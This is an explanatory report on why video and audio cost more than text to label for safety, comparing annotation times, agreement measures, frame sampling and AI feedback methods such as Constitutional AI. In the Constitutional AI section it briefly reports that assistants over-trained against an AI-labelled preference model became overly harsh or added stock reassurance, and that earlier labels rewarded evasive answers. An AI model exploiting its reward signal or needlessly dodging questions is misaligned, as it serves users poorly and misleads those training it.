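# Why video and audio are the costliest material for people to label for safety, and whether automated critics can take over

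## What is a safety label, and why would a model replace the person who gives it?

A safety label records a judgment about whether a piece of content is harmful, what kind of harm it does and, for video or audio, when the harm occurs. AI developers train and test their models on large collections of these labels, and online platforms use them to decide which posts to remove. Traditionally, the labels come from annotators, people who label items for a dataset. Video and recorded speech seem to be the most expensive material to label, because an annotator has to play a clip and cannot skim it like a paragraph. In 2022, developers began to hand part of the work of labeling text to other models, and researchers have since built models meant to judge audio and video as well.

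Take an invented clip of ninety seconds. Two teenagers sit on a flat roof and talk about school. At 1:12 one of them climbs onto the parapet, and a third person, behind the camera, laughs and says "go on, fly". At 1:20 the boy climbs down and the talk resumes. A dataset's designers could ask an annotator for any of these:

- a verdict of safe or unsafe: here unsafe, if the policy forbids egging people on to dangerous acts;
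- a category: dangerous stunts, or encouragement of self-harm, depending on how the annotator hears the laugh;
- a segment label, which marks when in the clip the harm begins and ends: 1:12 to 1:20;
- a comparison: this clip is worse than a second one in which the same dare comes with a crash mat in view;
- a written reason: an off-screen voice urges a boy to stand on an unprotected edge.

The clip adapts an example from *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which pairs the text "I want to fly" with a picture of a person on a rooftop. The paper presents a guardrail model, which is trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe. The model takes an item and a set of policy guidelines and returns three of the labels above: the verdict, the violated categories and a written critique. Training such a model requires examples that already carry those labels, and Zhu and colleagues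 assembled more than 210,000 of them, with critiques written by larger models.

Their format has no place to record when a violation occurs in a video, though platforms often need that information. *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes reviews at Google in which moderators (people who decide on posts for a platform) mark the violating stretch of a video and name the exact policy it breaks, from a rulebook that typically contains hundreds of policies. The labels can lead to a takedown, and they let the platform tell the uploader what was wrong and where.

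Developers use comparisons to train generators, the models that produce text, images or clips, to favour the sort of output that people preferred. All of these labels can also go into a benchmark, a fixed test set for scoring finished systems. The same label will not serve every use equally well. "Unsafe" is enough to score a guardrail model on the rooftop clip, but it gives little feedback to someone who uploaded an hour-long video.

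### Measures of agreement and accuracy

Suppose an experienced annotator and an automated critic (any model that judges whether content is harmful) both label the same 100 clips for safety. The annotator's labels are the standard for judging the critic's.

| | Annotator: harmful | Annotator: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic flags the clip | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Critic passes the clip | 2 | 82 | 84 |
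| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall is the share of harmful clips that the critic catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged clips that are harmful, here 8 of 16, or 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless clips that the critic flags, here 8 of 90, or about 9%.

The two raters agree on 90 clips out of 100, which sounds better than it is. A critic that passed every clip unseen would also agree on 90. Kappa corrects for this. The annotator calls 10% of the clips harmful and the critic 16%, so if both handed out verdicts at random at those rates, they would agree on "harmful" for 1.6% of clips and on "harmless" for 75.6%, or 77.2% in all. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover:

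$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.772}{1 - 0.772} \approx 0.56$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and the critic that passes everything would score 0. Kappa treats the two raters alike and needs no reference labels, so it can also compare two annotators when nobody knows who is right.

Precision is the measure most likely to mislead when applied to a different collection, because it depends on how common harm is. If the same critic, with the same recall and false-positive rate, is run on 10,000 clips of which only 10 are harmful, it catches 8 and wrongly flags 888, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The same imbalance inflates raw agreement, which looks excellent when almost everything is harmless. For that reason, Deodhar and colleagues reported precision and recall instead of the usual disagreement measures on videos drawn from live traffic,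 where violations are very rare.

Several safety test sets, by contrast, contain only unsafe items, and Zhu and colleagues report only accuracy for those. On such a set, accuracy equals recall, so a model that flagged every item would score 100%. Readers also need the model's false-positive rate from a test that includes safe items.

Errors in the reference labels also affect all of these figures except kappa. In the Google experiments, one expert reviewer per video provided the reference label, and the researchers scored two generalists against it. The experts had a better record, but they also had no fixed productivity targets and could spend more time on each video, so the "ground truth" partly reflects that extra time.

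### AI feedback and its origin in text

Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a preference model, which scores any response, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its responses score higher. This typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in its 2023 post on Claude's constitution that reviewing even a subset of outputs takes substantial time and resources.

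*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced all human labels for harmfulness with a short list of written principles, the "constitution". In the first of two training stages, a model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content, criticised its own answer using a principle picked at random, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

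Labelling happens in the second stage, where the fine-tuned model produced two responses to each prompt. A separate feedback model received the prompt, both responses and one of sixteen principles, set out as a multiple-choice question. One principle asked for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers recorded the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to the two options, so a close call went into the training data as, say, 55 to 45. These soft labels worked much better than hard ones, which record only the chosen option. The rest of the procedure was the same as with human feedback. The preference model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made this way and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons that still came from people. Using a model's judgements in place of human ones to train another model is called AI feedback.

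Crowdworkers then chatted with the resulting assistants and picked the better of two responses at each turn. They found the assistants trained on AI feedback significantly less harmful than those trained on human harmlessness labels. However, some of the gap may come from a change in instructions rather than from who gave the labels. The crowdworkers in this test were told to prefer an answer that engaged with a sensitive question over one that dodged it, when both were equally harmless. The human labels dated from an earlier period, when the instruction was simply to choose the more harmless answer, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that those labels probably rewarded evasion.

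Still, the same episode shows an advantage of the method. When the developer's idea of a good answer changes, human labels become outdated and somebody has to collect new ones. With AI feedback, the developer rewrites a principle and runs the labelling again. Bai and colleagues list this among their motives, and it should matter more for video, where people have to play every clip again to relabel it. Platforms do change their rules. Deodhar and colleagues, for example, mention the addition of a policy on Covid anti-vaccination content.

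In the experiment, assistants trained for too long against the AI-labelled preference model exaggerated the traits that scored well. They became overly harsh, or closed their answers with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". People still wrote the principles and 42,496 of the provocative prompts (a model generated the rest), provided all of the helpfulness labels, and judged whether the training had worked.

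By 2026 the method was an established part of training commercial models. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic has used it for every Claude model. Anthropic's 2022 principles ran to fewer than 350 words, but the constitution it published in January 2026 replaces the list of standalone principles with long explanations of the reasons behind them. Claude now uses that text to write training conversations and rank possible responses, among other things. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" applies similar feedback to models that reason step by step before they answer. AI feedback has taken over much of the labelling, but Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 still describes paid workers who select preferred responses, evaluate safety and try to break the models.

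A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), cites results in which AI feedback matched human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost. It also warns that a biased or overconfident judge distorts whatever the developer trains on its verdicts. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias". "Low-bias" is too favourable a description of people, given the evasive answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded. The distinction is still useful, because collecting more labels reduces noise but doesn't correct a bias that the labels share. If one of five annotators misses the dare in the rooftop clip, the other four outvote him. A critic that cannot pick up a mocking tone will miss the dare on every run,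 and will make the same mistake on every similar clip in the collection.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that once a model does the labelling, the preferences in the data can no longer be traced to any sample of people. They come from the developer's choice of principles and from whatever the labelling model learned in its own training.

### From text to clips, and what "costliest" means

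Constitutional AI had the advantage that its feedback model and crowdworkers judged the same text. An automated critic for video or audio may receive only a few frames or a transcript, in which case it judges something different from what the annotator saw or heard. The rest of this report covers why video and audio are so expensive to label, and whether automated critics can judge them well enough to do for them what AI feedback did for text.

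"Costliest" in the first question can mean three things, and the type of material that is costliest in one sense may not be in another. Suppose, for illustration, that an annotator spends two minutes on the rooftop clip and that the dataset collects three judgements per item, each being one annotator's verdict on that item.

Each item then takes six minutes of paid work. The cost depends on the length of the clip and how many people have to judge it, so items that annotators often disagree on cost more even if the clip is short.

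The time per label depends on how many labels each viewing produces. If an annotator spends two minutes on a video and returns only "safe" or "unsafe", that one label takes two minutes. If the same two minutes also produce a category, a segment label and a short reason, the average falls to thirty seconds per label. Deodhar and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave moderators a timeline with suspect segments already marked by a model. Compared with an earlier version that showed only a graph of the model's scores, review time per video rose by 3%, but the number of segment labels per video rose by 24%, so each segment label took about 17% less time.

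The cost of finding each harmful example depends mostly on how rare harm is. If one clip in fifty is harmful, annotators spend five hours reviewing fifty clips to find it. Text can therefore cost more per harmful example than video or audio if the messages a developer is looking for are rare enough. Filtering the clips first reduces the time. Among videos for which Google's models had produced a hint, 13 to 20% broke a policy. At a rate of one in six, annotators would need thirty-six minutes instead of five hours to find a harmful clip. But they would see only the clips the filter lets through. The critic in the table above would miss two of every ten harmful clips, probably the ones that are hardest for a model to recognise.

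## How long does it take to label a clip, compared with a text or an image?

A short formula gives the labour cost of a set of safety labels:

$$C = N \times J \times (pL + d) \times w + S$$

N is the number of items and J is the number of judgements per item. L is the average clip length, and p is the time an annotator spends playing and replaying a clip, divided by the clip's length. So p is 1 if she plays the clip once at normal speed, 2 if she plays it twice, and 0.5 if she plays it once at double speed. The decision time d is the time she spends with the clip stopped, such as when reading the question, weighing the policy and clicking. The wage is w. S is the cost of settling disagreements, usually the pay for one more person to judge the item. Fixed costs, such as writing guidelines and training annotators, are additional.

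The full time ratio is the time per judgement divided by the playing time L, which gives p + d/L. It falls as clips get longer because the decision time d is spread over more seconds of playing. A ratio measured on six-second clips is therefore a poor estimate for ten-minute videos. An image can be treated as a clip with L = 0, so labelling it takes only the decision time. For text, reading time replaces pL, the time spent playing the clip.

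### A worked case: 52,062 clips of Mandarin speech

*ToxicTone* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly all the numbers needed for the formula. Eleven native speakers labelled 52,062 clips of Mandarin speech, or 93 hours of audio, over about a month and a half. They either marked a clip as non-toxic or chose among six forms of toxicity (such as profanity, bullying and sarcasm) and five sources (such as specific words or a threatening tone). Four annotators judged each clip, and a fifth also judged it if the first four split evenly. The work took around 900 hours.

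Annotators made 208,248 judgements before tie-breaks, spending about 15.6 seconds on each. The clips average 6.4 seconds, so a judgement took about 2.4 times as long as the clip itself. Counting tie-breaks lowers that ratio slightly, but it would still be 1.9 if every clip had gone to a fifth annotator.

Luo and colleagues don't state a wage. At 9.60 dollars an hour, the rate in an American crowdsourcing study from 2016 that comes up below, the labels would have cost about 8,640 dollars, or 17 cents per clip. (The human review of 1,500 videos covered under "How well do models judge harmful video?" cost 974 dollars, about 65 cents each.)

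Settling disagreements probably took up a small part of the labelling time. If a tenth of the clips had tied, the extra judgements would have added about 23 hours. The fourth judgement on every clip took about 225 hours, and a toxic/non-toxic vote among only three annotators can't tie. But the fourth vote shows more precisely how contested a clip is, which matters to Luo and colleagues, who plan to release each annotator's verdicts.

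It is unclear how much of the 15.6 seconds annotators spent playing the clip and how much they spent deciding. They spent about 9 seconds deciding if they played each clip once, but under 3 if they played it twice. This makes a large difference for longer recordings, since a ninety-second clip would take 99 seconds with one playing and 183 with two. The same annotators, working the same way, would therefore have a time ratio between 1.1 and 2.0 on the longer clip, so the 2.4 is a figure for very short clips.

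*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of toxic speech in 30 languages, used only clips of 2 to 8 seconds. Annotators had reported struggling to understand anything shorter, and the team judged that longer clips could hold too much information to label at once. But cutting up a recording doesn't reduce the total playing time, and annotators have to make a new decision for every piece.

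### What the transcript filter saved, and what it may have lost

Luo and colleagues selected the 52,062 clips from about 770,000. They ran speech recognition on the whole collection and used a text classifier to score each transcript from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (very toxic). Only clips that scored above 0.75 went to the annotators. At 15.6 seconds per judgement, labelling the whole collection four times would have taken about 13,300 hours, so the filter saved more than 12,000 hours of work.

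However, the classifier used only words. The dataset's own example of sarcasm is "You are so smart, you are a genius", and a text classifier would most likely give that line a low score. Nobody labelled the discarded clips, so the number of harmful ones among them is unknown. The team did notice that the filter seldom caught explicit sexual speech, so they added 600 clips using a word list.

The labels are also heavily skewed towards words. Annotators named specific words as the source of toxicity almost 8,000 times and a threatening tone only about 560 times. Luo and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how people talk in the real world, but a filter that selects clips by their words would produce the same skew, and the dataset can't distinguish between the two explanations.

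Two thirds of the clips that passed the filter were non-toxic, so the annotators still worked more than three minutes for every toxic clip they found.

Costa-jussà and colleagues preselected clips similarly but deliberately included some that the text classifier had scored as clean. That seems the better design, since annotators can then find harm that the classifier missed. ToxicTone's 900 hours went mostly to labeling speech whose transcript already looked toxic.

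### Listening compared with reading

Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a meta-analysis of 190 studies. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and people reading in a second language are slower. The older textbook figure of 300 is based partly on a table of ten skilled readers, apparently MIT undergraduates. People speak at about 150 words a minute, a figure that Murphy, Hoover and colleagues (2021) cite in *Learning in double time*.

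On words alone, then, listening is only about 1.6 times slower than reading. That is a small gap for material with such a costly reputation. Most of the rest comes from shortcuts that text allows and from replaying. Ninety seconds of continuous speech contain about 225 words, and an annotator could get through them in several ways:

| What the annotator does | Words per minute | Time |
|---|---|---|
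| Scans the transcript for particular words | 650 | 21 s |
| Skims the transcript | 450 | 30 s |
| Listens once at double speed | 300 | 45 s |
| Reads the transcript | 238 | 57 s |
| Listens once at normal speed | 150 | 90 s |
| Listens twice at normal speed | 150 | 180 s |

The skimming and scanning speeds are estimates by Carver, a reading researcher who thought that people switch between five distinct reading speeds. Brysbaert found evidence that scanning differs from reading, but none for the other distinctions, so the skimming estimate of 450 is less certain than the other figures.

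Listening to speech twice takes almost nine times as long as scanning the same words as text. Listening once takes 1.6 times as long as reading, the second playing doubles that, and reading takes 2.7 times as long as scanning.

Scanning speed overstates text's advantage, though, because an annotator who scans finds only the words they are looking for and misses some harm. The MuTox guidelines include the threat "it would be a shame if something happened to your family", which contains no word worth scanning for. An annotator has to read properly to catch threats like that, which brings the advantage over one careful listening back down to a factor of 1.6.

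Silence raises the ratio of playing time to reading time. The table's figures are for clips in which somebody talks throughout. If the same ninety seconds contain only one exchange of twenty words, the transcript takes five seconds to read and the clip still takes ninety to play, a ratio of 18. The same applies to video in which little happens for most of its length.

### Does faster playback close the gap?

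Speech played at 1.6 times normal speed delivers words as fast as people read them. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a study of reading and listening rates, cites several experiments in which listeners still understood speech well at up to 275 words a minute, about 1.8 times the normal rate.

Murphy and colleagues tested this on lectures. They assigned 231 undergraduates to watch two videos of about 15 minutes each at one of four speeds, without pausing or taking notes. On a test straight afterwards, students answered 65% of the questions correctly after watching at normal speed, 60% at 1.5 times the speed, 62% at double speed and 55% at 2.5 times. Only the fastest group did significantly worse than the normal-speed group. Students who had not watched the lectures got 41%. Compared with them, the normal-speed group scored about 24 points higher, the double-speed group 21 and the fastest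 group 14.

Pooled results are less favourable to double speed. In a ScienceAlert article, the cognitive scientist Marcus Pearce describes a meta-analysis of 24 studies in which the loss was very small up to 1.5 times normal speed but moderate to large from double speed upwards. Huang, Du and Yang (2025), in *Facilitating or hindering learning*, pooled 12 papers and found that faster playback lowered retention test scores by about 0.4 standard deviations and raised the mental effort of watching by about 0.6.

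Individuals may also differ greatly from the average. Chung, Nam and Hong (2026), in *When Fast Becomes Too Fast*, showed 38 young adults informational videos at speeds from 0.75 to 2 times normal. Viewers with a high working-memory capacity kept up, while those with a lower capacity remembered significantly less at high speed. The small sample makes this weak evidence, but it is a reason not to set one playback speed for a whole team of annotators.

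All of these studies test how well people remember information. An annotator has to notice something, which may be easier, since she can stop the clip as soon as she does. But the laugh behind the camera in the rooftop clip might last only half a second, and at double speed it would last a quarter of a second. Playing clips at about 1.5 times normal speed looks reasonable for speech where the words matter most, but the lecture experiments don't justify any speed-up where the verdict depends on tone of voice.

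Annotators may not want to watch sped-up video either. In *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (2017), crowdworkers wrote timestamped descriptions of videos that played at double speed by default. Workers could slow the videos to normal speed or raise them to quadruple speed, and the median worker chose normal speed.

### Measured times for images and video

The cleanest measurement of the terms in the formula comes from Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Much Ado About Time*. Crowdworkers watched clips of household activities, 30 seconds long on average, at double speed, and ticked the activities that occurred. The researchers varied the number of questions Q that followed each viewing and fitted a line to the working time in seconds:

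$$T = 14.1 + 1.15Q$$

Viewing the clip (pL) takes 14.1 seconds and each question adds 1.15 seconds of decision time, so one yes-or-no verdict takes about 15 seconds. For images, Sigurdsson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people took in a picture within a few hundred milliseconds and answered a yes-or-no question in one or two seconds. A verdict on a half-minute clip therefore takes something like ten times as long as one on an image, even at double speed.

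The gap almost disappears when the worker answers many questions after one viewing. Answering 52 questions took 8.61 minutes per clip with a separate viewing for each question, and 1.10 minutes with a single viewing for all 52. The single viewing works out to 1.3 seconds per answer, about the same as for an image.

The 8.61 minutes work out to less than 10 seconds per viewing, but an average clip takes 15 seconds to play at double speed, so many workers probably skipped part of it. Sigurdsson and colleagues observed that workers who were asked only one question seemed to hurry through the video.

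Workers who were asked all the questions at once caught 45% of the known activities, against 56% for workers asked one question at a time. But the long questionnaire was so much quicker that several people could fill it in for the same money. Five workers answering all 52 questions took 6.3 minutes in total and together caught 85%, while one round of single questions took 7.1 minutes and caught 67%. Precision was about the same, at 81% and 83%.

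For safety labels, this suggests collecting the verdict, the category and the reason in one viewing, and paying more people to do it. However, Sigurdsson and colleagues counted an activity as present if any worker ticked it. That rule could produce many more false alarms for a contested category such as harassment, because people disagree about it more than they do about whether someone opened a book.

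Segment labels are a different matter, because the annotator has to find the boundaries of each event. Yoshida, Shibata and colleagues (2024), in *Action-Agnostic Point-Level Supervision for Temporal Action Detection*, timed eight workers on three collections of videos of human actions. The numbers are time ratios:

| Collection | Which actions occur in the video | One marked moment per action | Start and end of every action |
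|---|---|---|---|
| THUMOS '14 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 1.92 |
| GTEA | 0.93 | 3.03 | 4.49 |
| BEOID | 1.11 | 2.44 | 3.72 |

Marking when actions start and end took three to five times as long as naming them. THUMOS '14 was the quickest to label in every case because its videos contain fewer actions per minute and fewer kinds of action.

The 0.45 in the top row means that workers spent less than half the playing time on a video, so they must have skipped through it or sped it up. That works for volleyball, which anyone can recognise from a few frames. It would be risky for the rooftop clip, where an annotator who skips from 1:10 to 1:22 sees two boys talking. Sound recordings have no frames to skim, so people who label speech mostly can't use this shortcut.

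*SF-Net* (2020) is probably too optimistic about how quickly people can mark one moment per event in videos with many events. It claims that this adds almost no time to a normal viewing, since the annotator only pauses and picks a category. Yoshida and colleagues' workers took two to three times as long to mark the moments as to name the actions. Part of the difference on THUMOS '14 is that workers didn't watch everything when naming the actions, but the gap is just as wide in the other two collections.

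Labelling time also depends on the tool and the exact task. In *A Generalized & Robust Framework For Timestamp Supervision in Temporal Action Segmentation* (2022), annotators with a purpose-built interface took about 54 seconds to mark the start of every action in a one-minute video. An earlier study reported 300 seconds for full labels on a video of that length. Different annotators' start times for the same action varied by about 1.5 seconds (one standard deviation), so there is little point in marking boundaries much more precisely than that.

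At the slow end, *Heuristics2Annotate* (2021) reports that marking when each runner enters and leaves the picture takes about 12 minutes for marathon videos that average 95 seconds. That is about 7.6 minutes of labeling per minute of video, and the paper counts this among the less laborious ways to label such footage. A crowded street fight would presumably be closer to the marathon than to the volleyball, because there are several people to follow.

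In *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos*, the median time crowdworkers took to describe and timestamp the events in a video was 1.46 times the video's length. The mean was 2.88 times, so a minority of very slow jobs accounted for much of the total time.

None of these video experiments involved harmful content. An annotator who has to apply a policy will usually need more time to decide than these workers, who only had to recognise things such as a volleyball.

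### When text costs more

Someone reading 238 words a minute reads about four words a second. If the wage and the decision time are equal, a text costs more to label than a clip when it has more than four words for each second the annotator spends playing the clip. The break-even point is about 360 words for a ninety-second clip played once and about 50 words for an average ToxicTone clip played twice.

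Short clips often take less time to label than documents. A ToxicTone judgement took 15.6 seconds from start to finish. In that time, an average reader gets through 62 words, without yet judging them. Reading a 1,000-word document takes more than four minutes, enough time for sixteen ToxicTone judgements, and reading a 5,000-word chatbot conversation takes 21 minutes.

Wages can reverse the order too. Suppose that only a microbiologist can tell whether 300 words of laboratory instructions are dangerous, and that she reads them in 76 seconds, thinks for two minutes and earns 100 dollars an hour. Her judgement costs about 5.40 dollars. A crowdworker on 9.60 dollars an hour who plays a ninety-second clip twice and decides in ten seconds costs about 50 cents. Both spend a little over three minutes, and the text is still ten times as expensive. (Videos can need experts as well, like the reviewers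 who supplied the reference labels at Google, and then the developer pays for the playing time at the expert's rate.)

The claim that video and audio cost the most to label is strongest when comparing the same content in different forms. People on the same wage, judging with the same care, take longer to hear the same words than to read them, and every silence, replay and segment label adds to the difference. The claim probably also holds for everyday moderation, where a forty-word comment takes ten seconds to read and a video can run for several minutes. It doesn't hold for a six-second voice clip compared with a long document, or for text that only a specialist can judge. If a developer needs fifty answers about each item, a half-minute clip costs little more per answer than a photograph.

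## Why can an annotator not judge a video from a few frames?

A few frames are enough to recognise volleyball, but harm is usually less evenly spread, and sometimes no single frame contains it.

In the simplest case, a long, harmless video contains a few seconds of harmful material. The television station ABC13 reported a mother's account of a YouTube Kids cartoon she had put on for her son. She said that at 4 minutes and 45 seconds, a man walked into the picture and gave children instructions for suicide. An annotator who saw only stills from the first four minutes would have missed him. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) described a similar scene in a clip from a children's video game. According to Free Hess, the pediatrician who publicised the videos, the scene later turned up in several more.

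The order of events matters when a policy treats an attack differently from self-defence. For example, a clip might show a man in a red jacket punching a man in a blue jacket, who punches him back. If the order were reversed, the man in blue would be the attacker, but an annotator looking at shuffled stills couldn't tell the two clips apart.

A later passage can also change the meaning of an earlier one. Suppose a ten-minute video opens with four minutes of an extremist's speech, and then a historian rebuts it. An annotator who stops at minute three would see only propaganda and miss that the video condemns it. Closing credits can reveal that a beating was fictional, and a newsreader's commentary can show that it is part of a news report. A new context can also make a passage worse. CBS New York's *YouTube Put On The Defensive After Doctor Finds Suicide Tips* describes the scene in the game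 video as a "dark humor clip" that somebody had edited in. It may have been a joke for adults before it reached children.

### The chance of missing a brief event

Suppose a harmful event lasts e seconds and an annotator sees one frame every D seconds, with e shorter than D. The event begins somewhere in the gap between two frames. If it begins in the last e seconds of the gap, it is still going on when the next frame comes. If it begins earlier, it is over by then. When every starting point is equally likely, the annotator catches the event with probability e/D, so

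$$P(\text{miss}) = 1 - \frac{e}{D}$$

Nine evenly spaced frames from a 60-second clip are 6.7 seconds apart, so the chance of missing a two-second act is about 70% (1 − 2/6.7). To be sure of catching it, the annotator needs a frame every two seconds, or thirty frames. Looking at each for one second takes half the clip's playing time, and the frames include none of the audio.

Hateful passages can be much longer than two seconds. Das, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *HateMM*, labelled 1,083 videos from BitChute, a video site with little moderation, and had annotators mark the hateful passages. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Temporal Label Noise in Multimodal Hateful Video Classification*, later cut those passages out and found that they averaged 57 seconds. Nine stills would do very differently on different material:

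| Clip | Event | Gap between frames | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | A two-second act | 6.7 s | 70% |
| The 90-second rooftop clip | Eight seconds on the parapet | 10 s | 20% |
| A six-minute cartoon (invented) | A ten-second spliced scene | 40 s | 75% |
| An average hateful video in HateMM (154 seconds) | An average hateful passage | 17 s | 0% |

The formula gives only the chance that no frame falls inside the event, so it is a lower bound on the real error. A still from the rooftop clip can show a boy on a parapet but not the dare, and a still from a hateful video can show a man at a desk but not what he is saying. Yang and colleagues ran an object detector on random frames from the HateMM videos and found people in 65.8% of the hateful passages and 65.2% of the other passages from the same videos. The comparison is crude, because a person detector ignores flags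 and captions, but it fits the idea that hateful and other passages often look the same. Yang and colleagues also point out that an aggressive gesture in one frame may count as hateful only when seen with the dozens of frames around it.

Stills are even less likely to show who started a fight. If each punch in the car park lasts one second and the frames are 6.7 seconds apart, each punch has a 15% chance of appearing. If the chances are independent, both punches appear about 2% of the time.

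An annotator who plays short stretches of a video can still miss a brief event. If the annotator stops every D seconds and plays w seconds each time, the probability of missing an event that lasts e seconds is 1 − (e + w)/D, as long as e + w is less than D. An annotator who plays three seconds every half minute skips 90% of the video and misses a ten-second scene 57% of the time.

### The cost of finding rare harm

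If a share q of videos is harmful and each takes L minutes to play, annotators watch an average of L/q minutes for each harmful video they find. If 1% of three-minute videos are harmful, that is 300 minutes, or five hours. Finding a thousand harmful examples would take 5,000 hours. An annotator who watches a hundred such videos has a 37% chance of finding no harmful ones.

Checking a few stills takes less time per violation found than playing whole videos, but it misses most brief violations. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 three-minute videos each contain a single two-second violation. Playing every video takes 500 hours and finds all 100, if nobody's attention lapses. Looking at nine stills from each video takes perhaps ten seconds, or about 28 hours for the full set. Because the stills are 20 seconds apart, annotators find only about 10 of the 100 violations. They spend just under three hours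 per harmful video found, compared with five hours when they play every video.

However, the other 90 harmful videos are labeled safe. They make up less than 1% of the safe labels, so a spot check would probably miss them, even though they are 90% of all the harmful videos. A model trained on these labels would learn to treat brief violations as safe. Checking stills is a reasonable way to gather harmful examples quickly, but it can't reliably show that a video is harmless.

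People who build hate-video datasets usually shorten the search by looking where hateful videos are likely to be. Das and colleagues searched BitChute for slurs, and 40% of the videos they labelled were hateful. Their dataset has 431 hateful videos in 43 hours of footage, so annotators had only about six minutes of footage to watch for each hateful video they found.

For *HateClipSeg*, Wang, Wang and Lee (2025) searched YouTube and BitChute for more than 100 hateful terms and got 4,745 videos of three to ten minutes. To save labelling costs, they fine-tuned a vision-language model on an earlier hate-video dataset and kept only the 435 videos it classed as hateful. Annotators judged 380 of these offensive. The 435 videos average about four minutes. If the discarded videos were as long, watching them all once would have taken about 285 hours.

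The filter has the same drawback as ToxicTone's transcript filter, since nobody checked the 4,310 discarded videos for harm. A search for slurs would also have missed the YouTube Kids cartoon. Only 55 normal videos remain in the collection, so one wrong flag changes a critic's false-positive rate on whole videos by almost two percentage points.

### Why marking the harmful passage takes longer

An annotator usually notices harm after it has begun, so she has to go back to find where it started, and often again to check where it ended. *SF-Net* reports a timing test in which four trained annotators labelled 21 kitchen videos totalling 93 minutes. For each minute of video, they needed 45 seconds to list the activities and 300 seconds to mark where each one started and ended. Marking the start and end times thus took almost seven times as long, compared with the three to five times that Yoshida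 and colleagues measured. Kitchen videos are an extreme case, though, because one activity follows another almost without a pause.

The HateMM annotators worked faster. Four undergraduates practised on 30 videos that two PhD students had labelled. They then watched every video in full, labelled it "hate" or "non-hate", and marked the hateful passages and the targeted groups. Two undergraduates judged each video, and a PhD student broke ties. Each annotator took about twice a video's length on average, which implies some 173 hours in total before the tie-breaks. If the non-hateful videos took only one viewing, the hateful ones took more than three times their length.

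Yang and colleagues extracted 790 hateful passages from the 431 hateful videos, so most videos had only one or two to mark. This probably explains why annotation went so much faster than it did for the kitchen videos.

#### Disputed boundaries

The two annotators' verdicts in HateMM agreed with a kappa of 0.625, but Das and colleagues report no agreement figure for the passages they marked. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that when annotators draw their own boundaries, the quality of the annotations is hard to measure.

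Yang and colleagues think hate often builds up and fades gradually, so there may be no exact boundary to find. Part of their evidence is that hateful passages are louder than their surroundings but score almost the same on a measure of how noisy the sound is. I would expect similar noise scores anyway, because the speaker and the microphone stay the same whether or not the words are hateful. A gradual build-up is still plausible, since a speaker may spend a minute on innuendo before the first slur.

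Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by cutting the videos up before anyone labelled them. Software transcribed the speech and split each video at the ends of sentences. Where nobody spoke for more than 20 seconds, it split the video at scene changes. This produced 11,714 segments averaging 8.84 seconds, about 27 per video. The researchers inspected 250 segments and found that 90% were self-contained.

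Ten undergraduates then labelled the videos in pairs. Each annotator first worked alone, deciding whether the video was offensive, which kinds of offence it contained and which segments were offensive. The pair then discussed their disagreements, citing timestamps and specific cues, and each answered again on anything unresolved. A third annotator made the final decision on the 5.3% of videos where the pair still disagreed.

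Agreement is given as Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle questions with several answers:

| Question | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Is the video offensive? | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| Is the segment offensive? | 0.715 | 0.757 |
| What kind of offence is it? | 0.840 | 0.899 |
| Which group does it target? | 0.716 | 0.721 |

The first column is a better guide than the abstract's 0.817 to how far people agree when they work alone. Annotators agreed less about segments than about whole videos, which makes sense because two people can both call a video offensive while pointing at different parts of it. Some of the disagreement arose because each video had so many segments that annotators overlooked some, even after training.

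Wang and colleagues do not report how many hours the annotators worked. The videos run for about 29 hours in total, so two annotators needed about 58 hours between them to play everything once. At HateMM's pace, they would have needed about 115 hours, not counting any discussion.

#### What the extra work buys

A label for a whole video is wrong for much of its length. Yang and colleagues calculated that, on average, 33% of the playing time of a hateful video in the HateMM dataset isn't hateful. They trained and tested a classifier on whole videos and got a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes) of 79%. When they replaced the full hateful videos with just the hateful passages cut from them, the score rose to 99%.

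The second test is much easier, however, because people had already found the passages. When the researchers trained the classifier on cut-out passages and tested it on whole videos, it caught only 39% of the hateful ones. A developer who wants a critic to handle full uploads therefore needs to train it on whole videos as well as labelled segments.

### Large rulebooks and model hints at Google

Moderators have a harder job than the students who labelled HateMM, because they have to check each passage against hundreds of policies in limited time. They often must choose which parts of a video to watch. Deodhar and colleagues report that this makes them miss brief violations, and that two moderators may watch different parts of the same video and reach inconsistent results.

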